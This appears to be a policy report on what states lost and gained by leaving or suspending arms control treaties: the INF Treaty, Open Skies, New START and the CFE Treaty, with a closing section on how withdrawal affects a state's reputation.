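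The sceptics were right that hosting would be politically difficult. Japan has accepted the launchers only as a temporary presence. China objects to Typhon in both countries. Russia has protested to Japan, and its foreign ministry calls the deployment a threat to Russian security and warns of retaliatory measures (Xinhua, *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment*, 2026). Allied governments seem to have become more willing to tolerate such protests as they grew more worried about China and Russia.

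New START lasted another six and a half years, until February 2026, although many people had feared it would be the next treaty to end. Russia's war in Ukraine weakened it more than the INF withdrawal did. The NPT remains in force, though Arbatov warned that it might collapse too.

### Who bore the cost

Leaving the treaty did the United States little harm and gave it a useful weapon. The Army's Typhon launcher can hit large parts of China from the Philippines and Japan. The benefit is smaller than that range suggests, because American ships and submarines could already fire the same Tomahawk missiles. But the Army can now keep the missiles on land near China for years and launch them without asking the Navy. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Bartlett, who commands the battalion meant for Europe, said commanders previously had to request strikes at such ranges from other forces, usually the Navy,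 according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Europe Typhon battery fired first Tomahawk on Sept. 28*.

The main harm to the United States is any added threat to its forces abroad. At its estimated range, an Oreshnik missile in Belarus can reach American bases across Europe but not the American mainland. Part of this threat counts as counter-armament under the definition used for the five treaties, but probably only a modest part, since Russia could already attack those bases with other missiles and had fielded the 9M729 before the United States left the treaty.

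Russia is in a worse position than it seemed to expect. Arbatov thought the treaty mattered more to Russian security in 2018 than it had thirty years earlier, because American missiles could now move much closer to Russia. Those missiles have not appeared in Poland, but Typhon in Japan can reach parts of Russia's Far East, and Germany intends to have Tomahawks by 2031. Russia is partly responsible, because it built the 9M729, which gave the United States its legal reason to leave. But Russia can now deploy Oreshnik openly and gave up very little in return, so its overall loss may be small.

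America's European allies have done worst. They were not parties to the treaty and could not prevent its end, yet the missiles it banned mainly threatened them. They now face Oreshnik as well as the 9M729. The American launchers meant to deter Russia have not arrived, and Germany's own cruise missile, the Taurus, has a range of only about 500 kilometres. Pistorius said in May 2026 that the American decision "tears this capability gap open again". Germany will spend several years and an undisclosed sum trying to close it.

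The withdrawal did not cause all of this. Russia had already deployed the 9M729 while the treaty was in force, and the Trump administration cancelled the German deployment as part of a wider reduction of its forces in Europe. If the United States had stayed in the treaty, it would not have planned that deployment in the first place. The withdrawal's effect was to make Oreshnik lawful, and perhaps to bring it forward.

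The Asian allies are better protected than the European ones, but they took on a new risk. Chávez (2025), in *The Philippine Missile Crisis*, argues that the American deployment could hurt Filipinos most, because it has angered China and they live beside the launchers. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, rejects this, saying in Mint's *Why the Philippines is Central to America’s Strategy in Asia* that his country would become a target only if another state had bad intentions towards it.

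Chávez is right that a launcher able to hit China would be an early target in a war. But China would have reasons to attack American forces in the Philippines even without Typhon, because the northern islands lie about 100 miles from Taiwan and the United States has been upgrading bases across the country. The launcher may also make such a war less likely by making it more damaging to China. The Philippine government evidently thinks so, since it could ask the United States to remove the launcher but has kept it well beyond the exercise season in which it arrived. European governments have no such power over the missiles in Belarus.

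## Lost overflights, inspections and data exchanges

Arms control treaties between rivals usually give each side the same right to check on the other. A state that leaves can turn foreign inspectors away, but it can no longer send its own. The United States gave up its right to observation flights over other members when it left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia did the same a year later.

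Not every state that leaves a treaty loses information. North Korea had no inspectors abroad to lose, because the IAEA does the inspecting under the NPT. The United States and Russia checked compliance with the ABM Treaty using their own satellites, which they kept. The INF Treaty allowed inspections only for its first thirteen years, which ended in 2001, so neither country lost any when the United States left in 2019. But Russia gave up inspections and data when it suspended the CFE Treaty. The loss is easiest to measure for Open Skies and for New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

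### How an Open Skies flight works

The treaty sets a time limit for almost every step, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021):

1. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. The host has 24 hours to reply, and decides whether the team may use its own aircraft or must use one of the host's.
2. At least 24 hours before take-off, the team submits a flight plan. The host has four hours to review it and may ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons.
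3. The team flies the route with officials from the host country on board, and must finish within 96 hours of arriving.
4. The host receives a copy of all the data. Every other member receives a report on the mission and can buy the data.

The cameras on Open Skies flights can show details down to about 30 centimetres, which is enough to recognise artillery or armoured vehicles but not the electronics inside them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) adds that the notice period gives the host time to suspend sensitive exercises, so flights are poor at detecting anything that can stop or move within three days.

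The members also guard against secret filming. They certify each aircraft and its sensors in advance. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), covers over the camera windows can be removed only on the ground, and inspectors check them at each airfield on the way to and from the flight.

### Who flew over whom

The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. Smaller countries had to accept far fewer, and Portugal only two. No state may fly more missions than it must accept.

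Open Skies Treaty members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. Almost a third went over Russia and Belarus, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021), and NATO members agreed not to inspect one another. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* counts nearly 200 American flights over Russia and about 70 Russian flights over the United States. The Russian Foreign Ministry puts the ratio at about two to one, and its figure of five or six Russian flights a year implies a Russian total closer to 100.

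The two governments may count shared flights differently, since the treaty counts each one against every state that takes part. Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, researchers based in Germany, found that American aircraft made only 112 flights in those years, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*. Many of the nearly 200 American flights over Russia must therefore have used other countries' aircraft.

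The United States saw more of Russia than Russia saw of it. But Russia flew mostly over Europe, with only 12 per cent of its flights over the United States. If those were the 70 flights in the American count, Russia flew nearly 600 missions in all, roughly as many as the 500 or more it says it hosted. The exchange between Russia and the other members as a whole was close to even.

### What the United States gave up

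The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect on 22 November 2020. It ended American flights over Russia and American access to images from other members' flights.

Officials in the Trump administration thought this was no loss. "We get nothing out of it," one told Defense News in November 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty*. Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said that anyone could now download, "in a matter of seconds", commercial imagery that served the treaty's original purpose. He had a point about picture quality. The Jamestown Foundation's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow* notes that images from a commercial satellite were already on sale at a resolution of 31 centimetres, almost exactly what the treaty allows.

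Other American officials had found the flights useful. In *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020), a former senior official said the flights had photographed Russian railway lines, which are hard to capture in one satellite pass and help analysts judge how Russia could move nuclear warheads. The flights also gave inspectors a preview of sites they would visit under New START. The American agency in charge of the missions had proposed a record 21 for 2020, before the pandemic stopped them in March. Its director told Congress that each mission had become more valuable. He had a programme to defend, but the government would probably not have planned more flights if it had got nothing from them.

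The administration also complained that Russia was using its flights to photograph critical infrastructure for targeting. Critics replied that the images could not be both obsolete and dangerous. This is a fair objection to Billingslea's argument about commercial imagery, because other countries can obtain that imagery too. It is a weaker objection to the argument about American spy satellites, because Russia's satellites are worse and the same flight could be worth more to Russia than to the United States. Still, the benefit to Russia was probably modest. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the Navy's strategic weapons programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only "incremental value" to what Russia could learn by other means.

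The United States lost only a little useful information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty, since it had never flown even half the missions its quota allowed. In return, it no longer had to admit Russian observation flights or replace its two ageing Open Skies planes. Congress had set aside $41.5 million for replacements in the previous year alone.

Retiring the aircraft made the exit harder to reverse. One went into desert storage in May 2021 (Janes, 2021), and the Air Force retired the other on 4 June (55th Wing, *End of an era as final OC-135 aircraft officially retired*, 2021). President Biden had criticised the withdrawal during his campaign, but rejoining would have required new aircraft and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. His administration told allies that returning while Russia was still breaking the treaty could "send the wrong message".

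### What allies without satellites lost

Most members of the Open Skies Treaty have no observation satellites, and several, including the Baltic states, have no suitable aircraft either. They relied on joining other countries' flights or buying the images. George Shultz, a former American secretary of state, described the treaty as these countries' only means of getting timely overhead images.

The American exit from the Treaty on Open Skies at first led to few lost overflights. About half of the flights on American aircraft had carried European or Canadian observers, but Kütt expected European countries to make up the lost capacity, partly because Germany had just acquired a new aircraft. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the remaining members agreed in October 2020 on a full set of flights for 2021.

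In its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, the U.S. Department of Defense promised to "explore options" for giving allies more imagery to fill any gap. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, doubted that this would work well, because the United States would need time to declassify each image and agree with allies on how to handle it. He also expected governments to dismiss commercial images as doctored or biased. Open Skies photographs are harder to dismiss because officials from the host country were on the aircraft and their government has its own copy.

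In the seventeen months after the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than a dozen missions over Russia and Ukraine, including some outside the normal quotas, according to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2022). Thomas Countryman, a former American arms control official, wrote in *Trump’s Withdrawal From the Open Skies Treaty Is Reckless and Self-Defeating* (World Politics Review, 2020) that the flights revealed a massive Russian build-up on the border and may have deterred a more open invasion. The Russian Foreign Ministry counts nineteen flights in the summer of 2014 and claims they proved there was no build-up.

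The governments had the same pictures but disagreed about what the pictures showed. Sharing images makes it hard for a government to call a photograph a forgery, but it can still deny what the photograph shows. Countryman's suggestion that the flights deterred an invasion is plausible but impossible to check.

The allies' spending also suggests that they valued the images only up to a point. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out in 2020 that European countries could pool their money to build satellites and share the results, but were not doing so. The flights were cheap, and many governments were evidently unwilling to pay more for the information.

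### Russia's departure in 2021

For a year after the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia had the advantage. The United States could no longer fly over Russia, but Russia could still fly over American bases in Europe, and it shifted its planned flights over the United States to Europe. Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

Russia had demanded legally binding promises that the remaining members would not pass images to the United States or block Russian flights over American bases. Sixteen European governments rejected this ultimatum on 30 December 2020. The Carnegie Endowment's article argued that the images would have added little to what American satellites already supplied, and that Russia cared more about equal status with the United States than about security. Russia lost more of its ability to observe other countries by leaving than the United States had. It gave up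 flights over Europe and Canada, which made up more than 87 per cent of its missions, and it had poorer satellites to fall back on.

Russia's departure also hurt the allies much more than the American departure did. Thirty-two states remain in the treaty, but the NATO members among them do not fly over each other, and Russia was the country they most wanted to observe. The two governments disagree about whether the American exit prompted the Russian one. If it did, it led to the allies losing their flights over Russia, but the United States lost nothing further because it had already lost its own.

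### New START's inspections and notifications

Open Skies images supplemented satellite images. New START gave the United States and Russia each other's own figures for their nuclear forces and a way to check them, which satellites could not supply.

The treaty took effect in February 2011. The United States and Russia each declared the number, type and location of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers in a shared database, and updated the totals every six months. In March 2012, the United States declared 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia 1,492. Between updates, they notified each other of changes such as a missile launch or a bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or about five a day.

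Each country could also make eighteen inspections a year, and in 2011 both used all of them. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the data gave a detailed picture of each country's forces, inspections confirmed it, and satellites provided an independent check. To hide a missile, a country would have had to keep its declarations consistent with whatever inspectors and satellites might see.

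The most valuable part of the New START inspections was the warhead count. From outside, a missile with one warhead looks much like a missile with four. An earlier treaty, START, assigned each type of launcher a fixed number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that this gave an upper limit but not necessarily the actual number. New START limited the actual number, so inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it.

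Inspectors did not have to open many missiles to have a good chance of catching a violation. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one in five of its missiles, and inspectors open ten missiles a year, chosen at random. They have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. A month later President Putin suspended Russian participation, and by March Russia had stopped sending notifications, as the Arms Control Association's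 *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* records.

The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful" in a statement of 1 June 2023, quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It responded by withholding its own data and notifications and refusing to receive Russian inspectors, so Russia, which had kept American inspectors out, lost its own access to American bases. Both countries said they would continue to observe the limits on numbers, although neither could now check the other properly.

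The United States and Russia each lost the right to up to eighteen inspections a year, along with a steady flow of notifications. The loss probably mattered less to Russia, because the American government publishes much more about its forces and budgets than Russia's does, and Congress and the press examine them in public. A secretive state loses relatively little when mutual inspections with a more open one end.

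New START expired on 5 February 2026, and neither the United States nor Russia had withdrawn from it. *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) explains that the treaty had a ten-year term and allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the limits for another year. President Trump first called this a good idea but later said he wanted a better treaty, and his secretary of state said any such treaty had to include China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that the two countries had gone half a year without arms control.

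Russia's suspension was an exit, since it lasted until the treaty ended, and it accounts for the lost inspections and data. The expiry removed the limits on warheads and the legal basis for restoring inspections, but little verification was left by then. Not all of the loss after February 2026 can be attributed to the suspension, because inspections would have ended then anyway unless the two countries had agreed on something new.

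### What can replace the lost information

Governments can replace some of what these treaties supplied, though the substitutes vary a lot in quality.

| Information from the treaty | Best substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs of bases, railways and troops | A country's own satellites or purchased images | Flexible routes, and a copy that the other side has accepted as genuine |
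| Number and location of missile launchers | Satellites and other intelligence | The other side's own figures, and notice when something moves |
| Warheads on an individual missile | Intelligence estimates | A physical count |
| Regular contact between military officers | Other diplomatic and military contacts | Officers from both sides working together on the same aircraft |

Satellites work best for large objects that are hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union verified some of their agreements with satellites and presumably spies, without inspections. But satellites can miss even large objects, because they follow fixed orbits and cannot always be over the right place at short notice, and because clouds block their cameras. A rich country can reduce these problems by using radar and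 more satellites, while a small one has to buy images or ask an ally for them.

Intelligence can sometimes replace lost inspections. The United States identified Russia's 9M729 missile years after INF inspections had ended. But Russia never admitted that the missile violated the treaty, and a finding from an agreed inspection would have been harder to deny.

Satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. This matters more now that the limits have gone, because adding warheads to existing missiles is the quickest way for the United States or Russia to expand its arsenal. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News (2026) that each country could add several hundred, though it would take time. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thinks Russia could do so faster because it has active warhead production lines. The United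 States could probably detect activity at Russia's plants and bases, but would struggle to tell how many warheads each missile carried.

Official American estimates of Russian forces seem to have already become less certain. In January 2025 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during the previous year. With inspections and data exchanges, the department could have checked. The possible excess was small, which suggests that the estimates were still useful after two years without verification.

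Public figures have become less precise. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads. By February 2026 outside experts estimated that Russia and the United States each had about 1,700. Part of the difference comes from counting rules, since the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The American government does not publish the margin of error in its own estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has grown.

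The main danger is that military planners replace the lost information with pessimistic assumptions. If the United States knows that Russia has 1,500 deployed warheads, it can plan for 1,500. If it knows only that the number is between 1,400 and 1,900, a cautious planner will prepare for 1,900, and Russian planners have the same reason to overestimate American forces. Both countries may then build weapons that neither would have thought necessary if inspections had continued.

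## What Russia paid for suspending and leaving the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Russia stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty in December 2007, but NATO members kept sharing their military data with Russia for another four years and observed the treaty's limits on their own weapons until Russia formally withdrew in November 2023. By then they had long held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed, so Russia lost little when the limits ended.

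### How one state's exit releases the others

A state accepts limits on its army mainly because its neighbours accept them too. If it stops observing its limits, its neighbours will in time stop observing theirs.

How much a country loses by leaving depends on how many more weapons its neighbours would want without the treaty. Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 1,000 tanks each, and one of them leaves. If the other has 600 tanks and wants no more, the departing country loses only some protection against its neighbour later changing its mind. But if the other has 1,000 and wants 1,500, the departing country may soon face 500 more tanks.

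A NATO member can stop sending military data to Russia while still sending it to Ukraine. It cannot drop its ceiling on tanks for Russia alone, because the same total applies towards every other country in the treaty. This helps to explain why NATO members stopped sending Russia data twelve years before they gave up the ceilings.

### The ceilings and Russia's complaints

The treaty's ceilings applied to two fixed groups of states, the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact in 1990. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999) compares these ceilings with the weapons NATO held in January 1999, including those of its three new members, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

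| Weapon | Limit for each group | Limit for NATO with its new members | NATO holdings, January 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 22,664 | 16,540 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 35,039 | 25,185 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 21,503 | 16,403 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 7,532 | 4,587 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 2,288 | 1,367 |

Each group also had to keep some of its permitted ground equipment in storage. Of the 20,000 tanks each was allowed, only 16,500 could be in active units, according to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*. Members carried out some 6,000 inspections through 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, and Russia hosted about 50 a year.

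Russia objected most persistently to the flank limits, which were lower ceilings for the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, including Norway, Turkey and the Caucasus. Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that after the Soviet Union broke up, these limits cut through Russia's own territory and restricted where it could move its forces. In 1996 the members redrew the flank boundaries but kept the same numerical limits. Russia's last full data, from 2007, still showed it above most of the flank limits, according to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011).

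Russia also complained about NATO's enlargement. Poland formally stayed in the treaty's eastern group after it joined NATO, so the alliance could add Poland's permitted weapons to its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the limits applied to the western group, not to NATO as such. This is legally correct, but it would hardly reassure Russian generals, who would expect Polish tanks to fight on NATO's side.

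Based on the equipment totals, Russia has a stronger case about what NATO was allowed to hold than about what it held. By January 2007, the 22 NATO members in the treaty could lawfully hold 101,697 pieces of equipment, compared with a limit of 78,800 for the original western group. They held 61,281, which was below even the original limit.

The adapted treaty of 1999 would have met much of this complaint. It replaced the two groups' limits with separate ceilings for each country and its territory, and required a host country's consent before foreign forces could deploy there. It also loosened the flank limits enough to cover what Russia declared in 2007. Russia ratified it, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russian forces left Georgia and Moldova.

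### Four years of one-sided compliance

In June 2007 Russia called a special conference of the members and made six demands, including lower limits for NATO and the adapted treaty's entry into force. It failed to win full support for any of them. A month later President Putin announced the suspension, which took effect on 12 December.

The Dutch government's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record of the treaty's depositary, lists formal objections from six governments to Russia's suspension. Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as an unlawful material breach. Russia replied in July 2008 that a right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. Its critics had some reason to reject this, because a state that withdraws gives up its rights along with its duties, while Russia remained a party.

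The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that NATO nevertheless decided not to "respond in kind at this stage". NATO's members took part in the annual data exchange that week and in the next three annual exchanges. Russia therefore kept receiving NATO's figures while withholding the detailed data it owed in return. It also kept its seat on the Joint Consultative Group, the committee in Vienna where the treaty's members discussed it.

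Russia gave up its own inspections abroad when it stopped admitting foreign inspectors, although NATO members were still carrying out the treaty and would presumably have received Russian inspectors. In return, Russia no longer had to host about 50 inspections a year. By November 2010 it had refused 90 inspection requests from NATO countries, which evidently kept asking in order to put the refusals on record.

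NATO had reason to be patient. The U.S. State Department judged that no treaty member's breaches were "militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole". Russia had said it planned no massive build-up, and the department found that even the 2008 war in Georgia did not put Russia significantly further over the flank limits. NATO governments also hoped to bring Russia back into the treaty, which would have been harder if they had abandoned it themselves.

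Russia may even have gained a better offer by suspending the treaty. Later in 2007, NATO proposed that its members move towards ratifying the adapted treaty while Russia dealt with its remaining forces in Georgia and Moldova, and some members suggested that they might begin ratification soon. The threat to suspend probably helped, since NATO made the proposal after Putin's announcement. Russia did not accept the proposal, and the war in Georgia ended any serious prospect of bringing the adapted treaty into force.

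### The halt of 2011 and Russia's empty seat

NATO's leaders warned at their Lisbon summit in November 2010 that one-sided compliance "cannot continue indefinitely". Talks on a new framework failed the following year, and on 22 November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia annual data or notifications and stopped accepting its inspectors. Moldova, which was not in NATO but had Russian troops on its territory, took the same steps in December.

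The United States and Britain said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. The allies also intended to tell Russia voluntarily about significant changes in their forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*. Britain hoped the halt would encourage Russia to return to its obligations, but it did not.

Russia claimed not to mind the decision. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment on the Decision* (2011) said there was "nothing dramatic" about it and that Russia had not asked for the data since 2007. It said three other arrangements were enough: the Open Skies Treaty, a worldwide exchange of military information, and the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on sharing data and admitting inspectors.

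Russia's later behaviour supports its claim that what it lost was worthless, though a government that has just lost something has good reason to say so. Russia left Open Skies in 2021, and in March 2023 it confirmed that it had stopped supplying its yearly data under the Vienna Document. These were two of the three substitutes it had named, and it apparently gave them up because it cared more about hiding its own forces than about seeing NATO's. Much of the information about what NATO countries' armies own is public anyway. The British defence ministry published the CFE members' holdings every year until 2017, and stopped after nobody responded to a public consultation on ending the series (UK Ministry of Defence, 2017).

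Russia may also have been able to see the data through Belarus, a close ally that stayed in the treaty and kept receiving NATO members' figures after 2011. There is no public evidence that Belarus passed them on, but Russia could easily have asked for them.

Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. Leaving a forum can harm a state that has no other place to raise complaints or settle disputes. But this one had become less useful to Russia, because NATO governments regularly used it to protest about refused inspections. The governments had also shown that they could negotiate in a different format, since the talks of 2010 and 2011 included the six NATO members outside the treaty.

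### The withdrawal and the end of the ceilings

Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. It cited NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of weapons, and it called Finland's entry into NATO "the last straw". At the conference of members that followed, Russia said the United States and its allies would be to blame if the treaty collapsed.

On 7 November 2023, hours after Russia's withdrawal took effect, NATO announced that all its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American, British, French, Italian and Dutch suspensions began on 7 December. Germany's began in April 2024 because it gave 150 days' notice, as Russia had in 2007. By December 2025, when Kazakhstan announced its own suspension, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had notified the Dutch government that they had stopped applying the treaty. Ukraine, one of the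 other three, had in effect stopped applying it when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The treaty had no article on suspension, so most of these governments relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, meaning an unforeseen change that removes an essential basis for the state's consent and radically transforms its remaining duties. Germany said that without Russia its own obligations had become largely unilateral and had been "deprived of their most substantial reward".

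Russia's exit was the immediate reason for these suspensions. NATO members had kept to the treaty's ceilings through more than twenty months of full-scale war in Ukraine, and announced their suspension on the day Russia's withdrawal took effect. Most also cited the invasion, but Norway, which borders Russia, cited only the withdrawal.

In March 2023 Poland stopped applying parts of the treaty to Belarus because Belarus had supported the invasion of Ukraine, even though Belarus had not left the treaty. According to Belarusian lawmakers, the Czech Republic had taken a similar step in August 2022. These cases suggest that if Russia had invaded Ukraine but stayed in the treaty and complied with it, it would probably still have lost at least some countries' data and inspections. The ceilings might have lasted longer, since the articles Poland stopped applying did not include the one that sets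 the main limits.

Most NATO members kept open the option of resuming the treaty. The United States, France and Italy said they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could operate again, and Turkey called its decision reversible. Poland, however, said it might later withdraw altogether. Russia might eventually regain the limits on NATO, but several governments made this conditional on Russia's return to the treaty or an end to the war.

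### Whether the ceilings still restrained NATO

In January 2007 the treaty's NATO members held about 60 per cent of the weapons it allowed them and could have added some 40,000 more. Russia held 82 per cent of its limit, or 23,266 weapons out of 28,216, and could have added only 4,950.

There is no public total for 2023, but the gap had probably widened for much of the period. Britain's combat aircraft fell by 46 per cent between 2007 and 2017 and its attack helicopters by 48 per cent, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017). NATO countries were disarming mainly to save money, not because the treaty required it.

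The American government nevertheless said that suspending the treaty would remove "restrictions that impact planning, deployments, and exercises" (Sullivan 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). It had a reason to present the suspension as a gain, since NATO was losing a treaty it had defended for decades. But it could be right even though the totals were so far below the ceilings, because the flank limits applied to Norway, Turkey and the eastern Balkans, where a large reinforcement might have reached a local limit long before NATO reached its overall ceilings. NATO members also still owed notifications and inspections to one another and to Belarus.

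The ceilings might also have limited later rearmament in Europe. A country that bought weapons quickly could reach its national limit well before the alliance as a whole reached its combined limit. Russia has lost that protection, but if the war is what makes its neighbours rearm, they would have had a strong reason to leave the treaty once its limits began to constrain them.

Even then, the treaty covered only part of the border that worried Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty's framework when they became independent in 1991, and Finland had never joined. No legal ceilings applied to forces in these countries, so Russia had none to lose there by withdrawing.

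### Why NATO's build-up answers the war

The United States kept very few tanks in Europe for years after Russia suspended the treaty in 2007. It declared nine in 2014, 61 in 2015 and 108 in 2016. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) attributed the 2015 rise to the reinforcement of NATO operations. The increase began after Russia annexed Crimea, more than six years after the suspension. It was also tiny compared with a ceiling of 20,000 tanks, so the United States did not need to be released from the treaty to make it.

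Germany's deployment to Lithuania did not depend on Russia's withdrawal either. Army Technology's *Nato freezes Cold War treaty that limits troops on Russian border* dates the decision to send 4,000 troops to July 2023, a month after Russia gave notice but four months before its withdrawal took effect. The timing alone does not rule out the withdrawal as a motive. But Lithuania was outside the treaty, so Germany could have sent a brigade there at any time since Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, and it decided to do so only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

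Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine and more than a year before it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Neither had applied in the fourteen years between Russia's suspension of the treaty and the invasion. Finland joined in April 2023, and Russia then gave this as a reason for leaving the treaty, so the withdrawal cannot have caused Finland to join. Sweden joined in March 2024, after the withdrawal, but only because Turkey and Hungary had delayed its application.

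Russia therefore ended up with more NATO territory on its border and no treaty limits on the forces there. Only the adapted treaty could have set those limits. It was open to every European state, including Finland and Sweden, and the Baltic states had said they would join once it took effect. NATO had made the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia a condition of ratifying it, so Russia lost its best chance of getting those limits when it sent more troops there in 2008.

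## Whether lawful withdrawal damages a state's reputation

A state that follows a treaty's own procedure for leaving breaks no promise, but other governments may still become less willing to make agreements with it. The best evidence, a statistical study of 222 withdrawals, suggests that a state's former treaty partners later join about 8 per cent fewer treaties alongside it, while other states join as many as before. However, few of those withdrawals were from security treaties. The United States and Russia also signed new arms agreements with each other after each had left an earlier one.

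### What an exit could tell other governments

Some scholars see little reason for lawful withdrawal to damage a state's reputation. Schmidt cites the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes for the view that such withdrawal follows agreed rules. Governments put withdrawal clauses in treaties because they expect that a state may one day need to leave.

Helfer thinks leaving openly can even count in a state's favour. States can often cheat on treaties in secret, so a state that announces its exit and accepts the scrutiny shows a kind of respect for the law. But he also writes that exit can be "the ultimate act of disrespect" for international rules.

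Theories of reputation, such as Andrew Guzman's, instead predict that leaving one treaty makes a state's signature on the next look less reliable. Because withdrawals are public, every government would become more cautious, including those that never belonged to the treaty. George Downs and Michael Jones expect narrower damage, because they think a state has several reputations that vary with the issue and the setting. Leaving an arms treaty might then hurt a state in arms talks but not in trade talks.

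Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubt that reputation matters much. They think cooperation reflects states' power and interests, which leads to the byproduct argument described earlier, that an exit is only a symptom of a relationship that has already changed.

Schmidt proposes instead that governments learn mainly from their own experience. The remaining members of a treaty experience the broken commitment directly, bear its consequences and often have to defend the treaty in public, while outsiders only hear about the withdrawal. His example is the American exit from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran's president said the exit had destroyed mutual trust. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not a party, said he regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it.

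These theories make different predictions about who should cooperate less with the departing state, and when.

| Theory | Remaining members | Other states | When cooperation falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful exit is harmless | No change | No change | It doesn't |
| One general reputation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | After the exit |
| Separate reputations for each issue | Less cooperation on the same issue | Less cooperation on the same issue | After the exit |
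| Byproduct of power and interest | Less cooperation | No clear prediction | Before the exit |
| Direct experience | Less cooperation | No change | After the exit |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to, because a government considering a new treaty wants to know both whether its partner will keep the rules while bound by them and how long the partner will stay. A reputation for compliance, in the strict sense, concerns only the first question. The government can learn little about that question from a lawful exit, but quite a lot about the second.

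The worry that a partner will lawfully leave can be enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth $100 million a year to a country but requires it to destroy missiles worth $1 billion at the start. If its partner has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year, the treaty will last about 20 years on average and bring the country $2 billion. If the chance is 20 per cent, it will last about five years on average and bring only $500 million. The country should then refuse, even if it is certain that the partner would never cheat. The same doubt would matter much less for a treaty whose costs and benefits were both spread over the years.

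### How Schmidt measured the damage

Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, a public register of treaties. For 1945 to 2010, it lists 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties (those among three or more states) and 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound.

He focused on the first unilateral exit from each treaty, which gave him 222 cases. One exit makes others more likely, so the remaining members may already have adjusted their behaviour by the time a second state leaves.

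He measures cooperation by counting the treaties a state ratifies each year that the departing state has already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four.

He then compared each remaining member with up to five states outside the treaty that had cooperated about as much with the departing state over the previous four years. He also matched them on trade, national power, democracy and the number of treaties still open for them to join.

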